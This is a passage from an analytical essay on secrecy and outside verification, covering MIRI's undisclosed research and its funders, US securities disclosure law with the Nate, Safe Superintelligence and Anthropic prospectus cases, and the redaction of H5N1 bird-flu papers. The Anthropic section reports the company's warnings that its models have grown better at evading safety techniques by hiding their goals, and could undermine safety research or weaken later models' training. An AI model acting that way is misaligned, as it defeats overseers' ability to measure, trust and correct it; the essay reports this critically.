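Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had doubts about MIRI long before the secrecy began. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about the research agenda. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, it was not convinced that MIRI's approach was better than the alternatives, and had trouble judging the technical quality of the research. Even so, in 2017 it granted MIRI another $3.75 million over three years.

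By its next grant, in February 2019, Open Philanthropy had changed how it set the amounts. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers who read material submitted by several charities, discussed it and then each proposed how to divide a fixed budget. Each charity's grant was the average of the amounts they proposed for it.

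Averaging the members' proposals makes a grant less dependent on one person's quirks, but it can't supply information no member has. It can also dilute the view of a member who knows more than the rest. If four members propose $5 million for a charity and a fifth, who has spotted a serious flaw, proposes nothing, the charity gets $4 million. The discussion beforehand is meant to deal with this, but that only works if the fifth member is free to explain the flaw.

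Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* explains the February grant in two sentences. Open Philanthropy saw the pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as it had before, and the committee's combined judgement had set the amount. It repeated this explanation almost word for word for the 2020 grant, which was nearly three times as large. It did not mention the nondisclosure policy in either case, or say whether anyone on the committee had seen the secret research. The policy was surely a reason to reassess the pros and cons.

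The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund that supports work on risks to humanity's future, explained its reasoning at greater length. In April 2019 it cited logical induction, the skill and integrity of MIRI's staff, and the support of other funders (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). In the fund's *April 2020* (2020) report, Helen Toner recommended a grant, although she wrote that MIRI was a challenging organisation to evaluate, partly because so much of its research was not public.

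| Grant to MIRI | Amount | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years, including a later addition | Its earlier assessments; the committee's average |
| Long-Term Future Fund, April 2019 | $50,000 | Logical induction; trust in the staff; other funders' support |
| Open Philanthropy, announced April 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | Its earlier assessments; the committee's average |
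| Long-Term Future Fund, April 2020 | $100,000 | Track record; recent hires; a paper accepted by a leading philosophy journal |

The 2020 grant and the rest of the 2019 grant together gave MIRI $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy, roughly 60% of the budget that MIRI (2020) expected for 2020 and 2021. The 2020 grant alone was almost 13 times what the public had given in the December appeal. Individual donors who withheld money because of the secrecy could therefore put little pressure on MIRI to change its policy, as long as one committee was willing to fund it.

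### What the funders relied on instead

**Track record.** *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the philosophy paper that impressed Toner, is about how to make decisions when someone else can predict them. MIRI had presented it at a workshop in 2017, before the secrecy policy existed. Its acceptance showed that MIRI could produce philosophy that experts respected, but not whether a replacement for gradient descent was working. Logical induction, an older mathematical result, didn't test the new software either.

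The fund manager behind the 2019 recommendation pointed out that MIRI's core staff had worked on the problem when it brought them neither money nor status. The manager took this as a sign of integrity, and as a reason to expect that MIRI was often right even when its actions were hard to understand. Inferring integrity is reasonable, and honest people are unlikely to invent results. But they can easily be wrong about which approach will succeed, so expecting MIRI to often be right goes too far.

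The Long-Term Future Fund listed Open Philanthropy among MIRI's trusted supporters. By September 2019, Open Philanthropy was warning that individual donors sometimes thought it had investigated charities more deeply than it had. It admitted that it was not vetting or overseeing these charities as well as it would like. If funders rely on each other's judgment, a long list of supporters may rest on a single, not very thorough assessment.

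MIRI had hired Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell programmer, and early employees of several start-ups. Good programmers make a team more likely to build what it sets out to build, but they can't do much if the underlying theory is wrong.

The smaller fund's manager attributed the size of its 2019 grant to MIRI's finances rather than to caution about secrecy. In the manager's view, MIRI already had enough money, so another dollar would do more good elsewhere.

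Private briefings would have got closer to the research itself, but a charity chooses what to show, and the funder may not be able to follow it. Open Philanthropy had struggled to judge the quality of MIRI's work even when it could read the papers, so giving its staff access to the files would probably not have been enough. It needed an independent expert to examine the code and the failed attempts, then report, without describing the methods, whether MIRI was making progress. Even at $75,000, such a review would have cost about 1% of the 2020 grant.

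Finding the expert would have been harder than finding the money. Few people understood this kind of research, and most of those who did were probably MIRI's friends or its intellectual opponents. An outsider from machine learning might have dismissed the project as impractical. Soares guessed that most people outside MIRI would see no practical interest in the research, though many MIRI staff thought it had strong practical relevance.

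MIRI could also have agreed on targets in advance. Soares said in 2018 that MIRI had ideas about which short-term achievements would indicate progress. It could have written these down, with dates, and left a sealed copy with the funder. At the end of 2019 an independent mathematician could have opened the list and counted how many MIRI had achieved. The public would have learned only the count. Targets work badly for exploratory research, where a good team may discover that it was asking the wrong question, but if MIRI had missed one, it would at least have had to explain to somebody what had changed.

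### "Largely failed"

In December 2020, less than eight months after announcing its record grant, MIRI dropped the programme as its main focus. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their priority. One reason was that they thought powerful AI might arrive before such slow research could be useful. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the work.

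The funders may have been right to pay despite the failure. Open Philanthropy describes its philosophy as "hits-based", which means accepting many failures for the sake of an occasional great success. The grant was also for general support, so MIRI could drop a failing project without losing the money, which probably made it easier to be candid. A charity whose income depended on one project would have had a strong incentive to keep reporting steady progress.

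Outsiders still can't tell whether the research was a good bet that failed or a bad one from the start. Soares was unsure whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. The answer matters to anyone considering similar research, because trying again with a different team would make sense if the execution was poor but not if the theory was flawed. MIRI announced the failure without publishing the technical details that might have let other researchers identify the cause.

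It is also hard to know whether more openness would have exposed the problems sooner, but MIRI's own account offers weak evidence that it might have. During the pandemic, many of its researchers lived and worked together in the countryside, and they found that they got feedback from one another faster and changed direction more often. MIRI described the decision to move away from the secret programme as the biggest of these changes. If quicker criticism from colleagues helped, criticism from outsiders might have helped too, although outsiders would have needed a lot of time to understand the work.

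If the approach did not work, a rival probably had little to copy. But MIRI couldn't have known in 2018 whether it would work, and a failed project can still contain dangerous ideas. Outsiders can't tell from the public record whether the secrecy prevented any misuse.

MIRI changed course again in 2023, when it expected to give policy and public communications a higher priority than research because it had lost hope that technical work alone would be ready in time. Its 2025 fundraiser, the first since 2019, raised about $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* calls this the strongest result in its history. Donors can judge a public campaign far more easily than a secret research programme, but greater openness may have had little to do with the result, since many more people were also worried about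 AI by then.

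## Investors: Nate, Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic's share offering

MIRI's donors could stop giving if they disliked its secrecy, but had little hope of recovering money it had already spent. Investors have stronger rights. Under US securities law, they can sue a company that misled them into buying its shares, and the government can prosecute the people responsible. A company can still keep its methods secret, but it has to be careful that what it does tell investors isn't misleading.

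### What companies have to tell investors

The main rule against fraud is Rule 10b-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales. The rule covers start-ups raising money privately as well as listed companies. The part quoted in Manatt's *The Bounds of Silence* bars a company from making an untrue statement of a material fact, or leaving out a material fact if the omission makes its other statements misleading.

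A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. When an event is uncertain, courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would matter. A 5% chance of losing half a company's sales could well be material, while the certain loss of one small customer usually isn't.

The law treats silence more leniently than a misleading statement. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored No. 6 fuel oil, which is high in sulphur. A United Nations agency had adopted a limit on sulphur in ships' fuel that threatened much of the demand for this oil. Moab, an investor, complained that Macquarie had never told shareholders how much of its storage business depended on the oil. An SEC rule required companies to discuss known trends of this kind,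 and Moab argued that breaking the rule was enough to support a fraud claim.

The Court unanimously disagreed. Private investors cannot sue under this part of Rule 10b-5 over a "pure omission", where a company says nothing about a subject. They can sue over a half-truth, which the Court described as the truth "only so far as it goes" (quoted in Baker and Dikkers, 2024, *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*). In the Court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake and says nothing about it makes a pure omission, but one who tells the parents "I had dessert" tells a half-truth.

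An AI company that never mentions how it tests for deception has therefore made a pure omission. If it announces that its model passed nine safety tests but does not mention a tenth that the model failed, it has told a half-truth.

Companies can still face legal action for pure omissions. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that the SEC can act against a company that leaves out information SEC rules require. The law is also stricter about the documents a company files to sell shares to the public. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* explains that the Court contrasted Rule 10b-5 with Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933. Under Section 11(a), buyers can sue if the company left out a material fact that the rules required, even if it said nothing misleading about the subject. They don't have to prove that the company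 meant to deceive them.

None of this forces a company to publish its methods. The SEC requires a description of the business, its finances and its main risks. An investor can usually judge how much a trade secret matters to the business without learning the secret.

Companies must also file their most important contracts, which may contain prices or technical specifications that competitors would like to see. Since 2019, companies have been allowed to black out parts of a contract without asking the SEC first. A company may hide only terms that are not material and that it normally treats as confidential. It must mark each gap and say on the first page that it has left something out. SEC staff can ask for the full version and the company's reasons, and can tell it to restore the text if the reasons are poor.

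The materiality condition makes this rule much stricter than the customs of scientific publishing. A company may not black out a contract term that a reasonable investor would want to know, whereas *Nature* let DeepMind withhold AlphaFold 3's code even though referees wanted it. But the company itself first decides what is material, and other readers have to trust that the SEC would catch a bad decision.

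Defence contractors follow a separate rule for classified information, which the SEC forbids companies to include in their filings, however important it is to investors. The company instead files a statement from the relevant government department confirming that the material is classified or that officials are still deciding. Investors may still learn the financial consequences. In July 2025 the aircraft maker Lockheed Martin reported a $950 million loss on a classified programme without revealing what it was building. The department's statement gives investors outside confirmation of the reason for the secrecy, which they don't get when a company says that something is a trade secret.

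### Nate

Albert Saniger founded the shopping app Nate in 2018. A shopper who found a pair of trainers on a website could tap "buy" in the app, and Nate would choose the size, fill in the delivery and payment details and place the order. Saniger told investors that AI did all this without human help, except in a few "edge cases", and raised more than $40 million.

In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the app's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors, many in a call centre in the Philippines, were placing the orders by hand. Nate had bought some AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but it could never complete purchases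 consistently. Saniger had repeatedly told investors that Nate didn't use bots, but before the 2021 holiday season he had engineers write simple ones to handle some of the orders.

Prosecutors say that Saniger kept the automation rate from investors and most of the staff. He allegedly told employees not to reveal it, restricted access to the internal dashboard that displayed it, and called the data a "trade secret".

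That excuse should have worried investors. The automation rate is evidence about whether a method works, and knowing it would hardly help a competitor build a shopping robot. A company may have good commercial reasons to hide the figure from customers and rivals, but an investor about to put in millions of dollars can insist on seeing it in confidence.

Investors would have learned little by testing the app themselves, because the trainers arrived whether a machine or a person had ordered them. The investors needed access to the order system, where an accountant could have picked ten recent orders at random and traced how each one went through. If people handled only Saniger's edge cases, and those made up, say, one order in ten, the chance of finding that people had handled all ten sampled orders would be one in ten billion. This check would have taken perhaps a day and exposed none of Nate's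 software.

In 2022, well before the charges, the technology news site The Information reported that Nate relied on human workers. A contractor willing to talk to a journalist may be a better source on this kind of claim than a company's pitch to investors.

When prosecutors announced the charges, they stressed that these were only accusations. Saniger faced up to 20 years in prison on each of the two counts, and the SEC had filed a parallel civil suit.

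If the allegations are true, this is an easy case legally, because Saniger gave investors a false answer to a direct question. It would have been harder if he had said only that Nate "uses AI to help people shop", which is as vague as many companies' descriptions of their products. Nate owned some AI, so the statement would have been accurate, and a court would have had to decide whether the missing information made it misleading.

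### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The founders said that, to avoid distraction, they would sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people. SSI raised $1 billion that September and about $2 billion more in April 2025. Press reports put its value at about $5 billion in the first round and $32 billion in the second.

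SSI released no model during this period and said very little about its methods, yet its value rose more than sixfold in seven months. Outsiders can't tell whether investors saw encouraging results in private or became keener on AI companies in general.

They could examine several things other than the research:

- **The founders' record.** Sutskever had helped build AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that persuaded many researchers to take neural networks seriously, and had led research at OpenAI for years.
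- **The budget.** Investors could ask how much SSI planned to spend on staff and computing, and how long the money would last.
- **The terms of the deal.** These include the price, any say in how founders run the company, and what happens to founders' shares if they leave.

Like the funders who trusted MIRI's staff, these investors were betting mainly on people, who can leave. Gross left to join Meta in the summer of 2025, within about three months of the second deal, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

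Venture capital firms can tolerate this sort of ignorance better than most investors because they expect most of their investments to fail. Suppose an investor thought SSI would be worth $1 trillion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. At a price of $32 billion, the investment would break even at a 3.2% chance of success, ignoring the time it would take and any new shares SSI might issue. Early research results would have to be very bad to persuade the investor that the chance was below 3%. The investor would therefore have less reason to insist on seeing them than a grant-maker who needed to know whether a particular method worked.

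SSI's openly declared silence differs from what Saniger allegedly did because SSI's investors knew what information they lacked. They could ask for a lower price, invest less or decline to invest. Someone who believes a false automation rate can't respond in these ways because they don't see the risk. This is a good reason for the law to punish lies more readily than silence, at least when the investors are professionals who can protect themselves.

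SSI's silence protects it only on subjects it has said nothing about. If SSI falsely told an investor that its method had passed an important test, Rule 10b-5 would apply just as it does to Nate. Even the word "safe" in the company's name might raise questions, although a court would probably treat it as a goal rather than a statement of fact.

Investors also had little financial reason to examine whether SSI's methods were safe. They needed to know whether the company would succeed, and a dangerous system might still be very profitable for a while. Outsiders can't judge whether SSI's secrecy has kept anything valuable from competitors, because they don't know what the company has found.

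### Anthropic's prospectus

Private investors can ask a company for more information before they invest. People who buy shares in a public offering have to rely mostly on the prospectus, in which the company describes itself and its risks. Anthropic produced its prospectus in stages.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic filed or did | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Sent the SEC a confidential draft | That the draft existed |
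| 26 October | Filed the first public version | Six months of results, the company's structure and its risks |
| 2 November | Filed an amendment | Third-quarter results; that it might "imminently" meet its threshold for AI-accelerated progress |
| 10 November | Filed a second amendment | The price range; that it had met the threshold |
| 19 November | Shares began trading | The market's opinion |

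In June, Anthropic (2026) announced the confidential draft without giving a price or the number of shares. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, noted that a company can withdraw such a draft at any time, and that the public sometimes never hears about it. A company that goes ahead must publish the prospectus and every earlier draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic announced its price range 15 days after the public filing.

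SEC staff therefore had almost five months with the document before anyone else saw it, while the public had 24 days before trading began. The SEC also publishes its correspondence with companies, including any questions its staff asked, but normally waits at least 20 business days after the review ends, so people who bought shares on the first day could not read it beforehand.

When SEC staff review a filing, they mainly check that the company has covered the required subjects clearly and consistently. They don't inspect its models or test whether its claims are true. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and it's a crime to suggest otherwise.

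Investors learned a good deal about what Anthropic pays for computing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that short-term computing contracts cost the company $5 billion in the third quarter, about 29% of its revenue. Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, including about $121 billion for Google's cloud service. Stanford's transparency researchers had struggled to get this kind of information from AI companies. A competitor could judge the scale of Anthropic's plans from these totals but could not work out how the company trains a model.

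The SEC asks companies how far their business depends on patents and other intellectual property, but it doesn't require them to reveal their trade secrets. Anthropic told investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. Competitors could in principle copy this easily, since they already have models that write code. The disclosure matters a great deal to anyone judging Anthropic's safety claims, because a model with hidden faults could be helping to design the tests meant to find them.

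*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that misbehaving models could undermine its safety research or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. The company also said that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by hiding their goals, and that its ability to measure how well they were aligned "may decline as a result". It added that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

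Nolan thought these might be the wildest warnings any company had given before a share offering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic had played down the danger "quite a lot". Nolan was comparing the warnings with those of ordinary companies, which don't warn that their products might end humanity, while Mowshowitz was comparing them with the size of the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. But the word "could" fits a one-in-a-million risk as well as a one-in-four risk, so an investor who read only the quoted warnings couldn't tell which Anthropic meant.

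A warning that something "could" happen may also be a half-truth if it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for warning of possible security problems when it allegedly knew of a real one. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company that warned its models could misbehave after its staff had already seen them do so. Anthropic avoided this in one of its warnings by saying that its models had already become better at evading safety techniques. Checking the other warnings would require Anthropic's internal records.

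### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds at which the company must take extra precautions. One is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", meaning AI is greatly speeding up the development of better AI. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects such a speed-up.

On 2 November Anthropic told investors that its internal estimates and expectations for future models suggested it "may imminently meet" this definition. Eight days later, it said in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met the definition. The company based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR, an outside evaluator with access to internal data, had estimated five days earlier that Anthropic's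 models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

Acting on expectation makes sense as a safety policy, because a company that waits for clear proof may have too little time to prepare if AI starts to improve itself quickly. Anthropic also volunteered an uncomfortable fact during the largest share sale in history.

The statement is much weaker as information for investors. To test it, they would need to know what speed-up Anthropic expected and when, how much of it AI would cause, and what result would prove the forecast wrong. Anthropic also wrote the threshold itself and could change it. The contents list of its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on an "updated threshold" for the automation of AI research, so the company had revised its definition not long before deciding that it had met the threshold.

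It isn't obvious whether a dishonest company would be tempted to overstate or understate its progress. Faster progress alarms people who worry about safety, but investors may see it as very good news. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's central business plan was "closing the loop", so that AI improves AI, and that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. On that reading, meeting the threshold sounds like a sign that the plan is working. Anthropic set its price range at $70 to $78 a share on the day it announced that it had met the threshold. The final price was $83, and the shares opened at $111.50, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. The announcement didn't frighten buyers away, though nobody can say whether it attracted any.

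An investor who later felt misled would have a difficult case. In a 2015 decision about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong. The investor would have to show that Anthropic didn't believe its stated expectation, or that the statement was misleading because it left out facts about the basis for that expectation. A 1995 law gives companies extra protection for forecasts, but it excludes initial public offerings, so Anthropic could not rely on that defence for its prospectus.

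If Anthropic had left a sealed forecast with an outsider, investors could have checked later whether its expectations were accurate. A sealed forecast would also have strengthened OpenAI's claim about GPT-4.

Two weeks after the shares began trading, the company published something more useful than a bare assertion. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released a chart of how Anthropic's "pretraining loss" has fallen over time, after OpenAI had published its own. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. For a text of *N* words or word fragments, it is

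*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. Researchers often convert it into "perplexity", which is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. If the loss falls from 2.08 to 1.95, the perplexity falls from 8 to about 7.

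Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that laboratories rarely share this kind of data. The chart shows outsiders how quickly the company's raw models are improving but not what it did to improve them, much as OpenAI's chart of its GPT-4 forecast did in 2023. Anthropic's chart can't show whether the company has met the threshold. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, the skills that would let AI speed up research. Even a sharp improvement in the loss wouldn't show whether AI or human researchers had caused it.

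### What a buyer of Anthropic's shares could verify

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion. Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reports that it set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary members of the public. Those buyers had the same prospectus as everyone else but could not ask for a private look at the research. They could check some statements far more fully than others.

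| Statement | Who could check it | What an ordinary buyer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and spending | Auditors, for the annual accounts; the third-quarter figures were unaudited | Rely on the auditors |
| Commitments to buy computing | Suppliers such as Google | Compare the suppliers' own filings |
| What released models can do | Any customer | Try them |
| Models do a growing share of the safety research | Staff and evaluators with inside access | Trust Anthropic or the evaluators |
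| AI will dramatically accelerate progress | People who have seen the internal forecasts | Wait and see |

The 22 banks that sold the shares, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, could have looked further. Under Section 11, buyers can sue the banks as well as the company if the prospectus is misleading, and the banks' main defence is that they investigated it reasonably. They can ask confidential questions and hire technical experts, so they are in roughly the position of a referee who has signed a confidentiality agreement. But the company pays them to sell its shares, and they publish no report of what they checked, so a buyer can't tell whether anyone asked to see the forecasts behind the statement on AI-accelerated progress.

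Ordinary shareholders are unlikely to see much more of the research now that the shares are trading. SEC rules generally stop a listed company from telling selected investors important facts that it hasn't made public, unless those investors agree to keep them confidential. An investor who agrees usually can't trade until the facts become public. These rules are fair to small shareholders, but they also mean that a venture capital firm considering a start-up may see more of its research than anyone who buys Anthropic shares on the stock market sees of Anthropic's.

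### People who own no shares

Most people whom a dangerous AI system might harm will never own shares in the company that built it. Securities law still gives them some indirect help. They can read a prospectus for free, and what a company writes there is probably more reliable than what it writes on its blog, because investors can sue over it. Journalists and researchers can also compare the prospectus with the company's other statements. The public doesn't get this help with a company like SSI, which raises money privately and publishes no prospectus.

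The law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, which can be very different from what matters to everyone else. Anthropic valued itself at about $1.3 trillion when it set its price range, according to ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026). If a company worth that much had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $20 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be $20 billion. Shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares, so their part of the expected loss would be at most $1.3 billion, or 6.5%. Insurance might cover some of the rest, but Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might not have enough money to cover a catastrophe.

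A risk of this size might still be material, since shareholders would care about losing everything. Smaller harms are less likely to be material. If a fault in a model cost strangers $50 million and the company faced no lawsuits and lost no customers as a result, a reasonable investor in a trillion-dollar company might not care.

Nate's customers also thought that software was entering their addresses and payment details, while contractors overseas were allegedly completing the purchases by hand. Prosecutors charged Saniger with deceiving investors, so the charges did not depend on whether customers minded.

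Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". But in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. In a listed company, they must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, the threshold is about 24,000 shares.

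## Biology papers with details removed: bird flu and botulinum toxin

Between 2011 and 2015, biologists had two disputes over whether details in a scientific paper could help someone start an epidemic or poison a crowd. In the first, the US government asked two groups of virologists studying bird flu to leave details out of their papers, then changed its mind. In the second, scientists kept the genetic sequence of a botulinum toxin out of their own papers, and other laboratories later found that the scientists' most alarming claim was wrong.

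### Two bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but it often kills those it does infect. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for the US Congress (Gottron and Shea, 2013). The virus does not pass easily from person to person, and virologists did not know whether it ever could.

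In 2011 two groups reported that H5N1 bird flu could gain the ability to spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his group's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both groups but learned that the results were dual-use only when the manuscripts reached the journals. By then Fouchier had already announced his findings at a meeting in Malta, according to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office.

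The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts in biology, law and security, to read the manuscripts. The board thought the warning was too important to suppress. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without "the methodological and other details that could enable replication". It also wanted the authors to explain the possible benefits of the research and the safety precautions they had taken.

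CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called the request unprecedented. It was not binding, since the US health department, which includes NIH, had no authority over the journals. Gottron and Shea note that the department had already failed once to discourage a journal from publishing a worrying paper. Both research groups reluctantly agreed to the redactions. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported that the editors of *Nature* and *Science* reserved judgement until the government explained how genuine researchers would get the missing information.

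### The sharing system that nobody built

The editors' condition was reasonable, because a health ministry reading a redacted paper would learn that H5N1 might become much more dangerous, but not what to look for in samples from local poultry markets. In December 2011 officials said they would try to build a secure system for giving the full papers to legitimate scientists and health officials around the world.

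By late March, officials had given up on sharing the details with only some people. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said they had told members that "various legal and security impediments" made this impossible. GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) explains that the board then had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

Export law was one of the obstacles. Basic research is normally exempt from export licensing only if the researchers share it openly, so the two groups lost the exemption when they agreed to limit circulation. When the board met again in March, the American and Dutch governments had to issue special licences before foreign experts at the meeting could read the revised manuscripts. The experts got paper copies and had to hand them back. Officials could do this for one meeting, but they could hardly do it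 for every flu laboratory in the world.

Flu research also depends on countries sending virus samples abroad. Under an international agreement, countries that supply samples are supposed to share in the benefits of the research. An expert panel that WHO convened in February 2012 worried that some countries would see restricted access as a breach of this agreement and stop sending samples. The panel recommended publishing both papers in full. Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB and attended the meeting, was disappointed, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

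Gottron and Shea list other unanswered questions, including who would store the information, who would vet scientists and how to punish anyone who passed it on. A larger group makes a leak more likely. If 1,000 people had access and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking the details in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 63%. With 50 people it would be about 5%, but so few people could hardly watch for dangerous flu strains everywhere.

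Some of these problems might have been solvable with more time. The security scholar John Steinbruner and his collaborators had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need a system for sharing such information. Officials began to design one only after the two papers were ready to print.

### The board changes its mind

The NSABB met on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. Its members questioned the authors, saw unpublished data on how the virus was spreading and heard a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

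NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasoning. The majority thought the papers were not "immediately enabling", because neither seemed to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals. They also thought that the findings might help health officials monitor wild viruses and choose vaccines, and that American secrecy could damage international cooperation on flu.

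The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper did describe such a virus and that somebody could misuse it in the near future. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might not evolve as the laboratory viruses had, and concentrating on the laboratory findings could distract from more important changes. Existing surveillance was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

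All 18 voting members could read the full manuscripts and question the authors, and they still disagreed about what one paper would enable a reader to do. A confidential panel reviewing an AI company's safety evidence, as Vishwarupe and colleagues propose, could easily split in the same way. The public would learn much more from the vote and the dissenters' reasons than from the verdict alone.

It is hard to tell why the board reversed itself. It officially cited clearer manuscripts and new information, but Imperiale's account suggests that the collapse of the sharing system also mattered a great deal. Gottron and Shea point out that the board did not rank its reasons. Because some of the new information was classified or unpublished, outsiders could not judge whether the papers had turned out to be less dangerous or the board had run out of alternatives.

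Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained to NIH that a flawed review had led to flawed decisions. He had, however, voted to publish one of the two papers, according to The Scientist's *Flu Review Criticized*.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. The request for redaction had delayed them by roughly four and six months respectively, but it kept none of their contents secret after publication. However, the board advised Fouchier not to add information that would enable someone to build a virus both highly lethal and airborne.

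The two journals drew different conclusions from the affair. *Nature*'s editors, who had commissioned their own risk assessment, said they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers in future. *Science*'s editors supported an international system for sharing information too dangerous to publish.

### Was redaction a good idea?

The best argument for redaction was that the public could get most of the benefit from the conclusion, while an attacker would need the details. For example, health officials could prepare for a more contagious virus once they knew one was possible. Full instructions might also let people repeat work they could not have developed themselves. Redacted details could still be released later, but publication could not be undone.

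The NSABB's standard allowed restrictions if misuse would be so serious that "no amount of potential benefits can justify the risks". A pandemic could meet that standard even if the chance of one was small, so supporters of restrictions did not have to believe that an attack was likely. But because nobody could measure that chance, the standard could also justify suppressing almost any paper about a dangerous enough virus.

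Zimmer's *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* quotes Vincent Racaniello, a Columbia University virologist and one of the plan's strongest critics. Racaniello argued that scientific papers are meant to let others repeat the findings, and that putting security ahead of this would set a dangerous precedent. He also thought the board had no scientific basis for assuming that Fouchier's findings would affect how the virus spreads. That last argument also weakens the case for publishing the details, because findings that mean little outside the laboratory are of little use to health officials.

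Gottron and Shea add two practical objections to redaction. Copying the work would take considerable skill even with the full papers, so publication helped amateurs less than some people feared. Redaction might also have protected less than its supporters hoped, since scientists discuss their results at conferences long before publishing them, and a foreign journal or a website could print what an American journal left out.

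Some scientists worried less about the papers than about a virus escaping from a laboratory, which redaction could not prevent. Many leading flu researchers, including both groups, voluntarily stopped this kind of experiment in January 2012 and resumed a year later.

### The Dutch export licence

Dutch officials also told Fouchier that he needed an export licence for his manuscript. The American dispute had taken the Dutch government by surprise, and officials saw export control as the only instrument they had. Fouchier said that *Science* would have a constitutional right to publish the paper once he had formally submitted it, and that the Dutch government wanted to prevent this.

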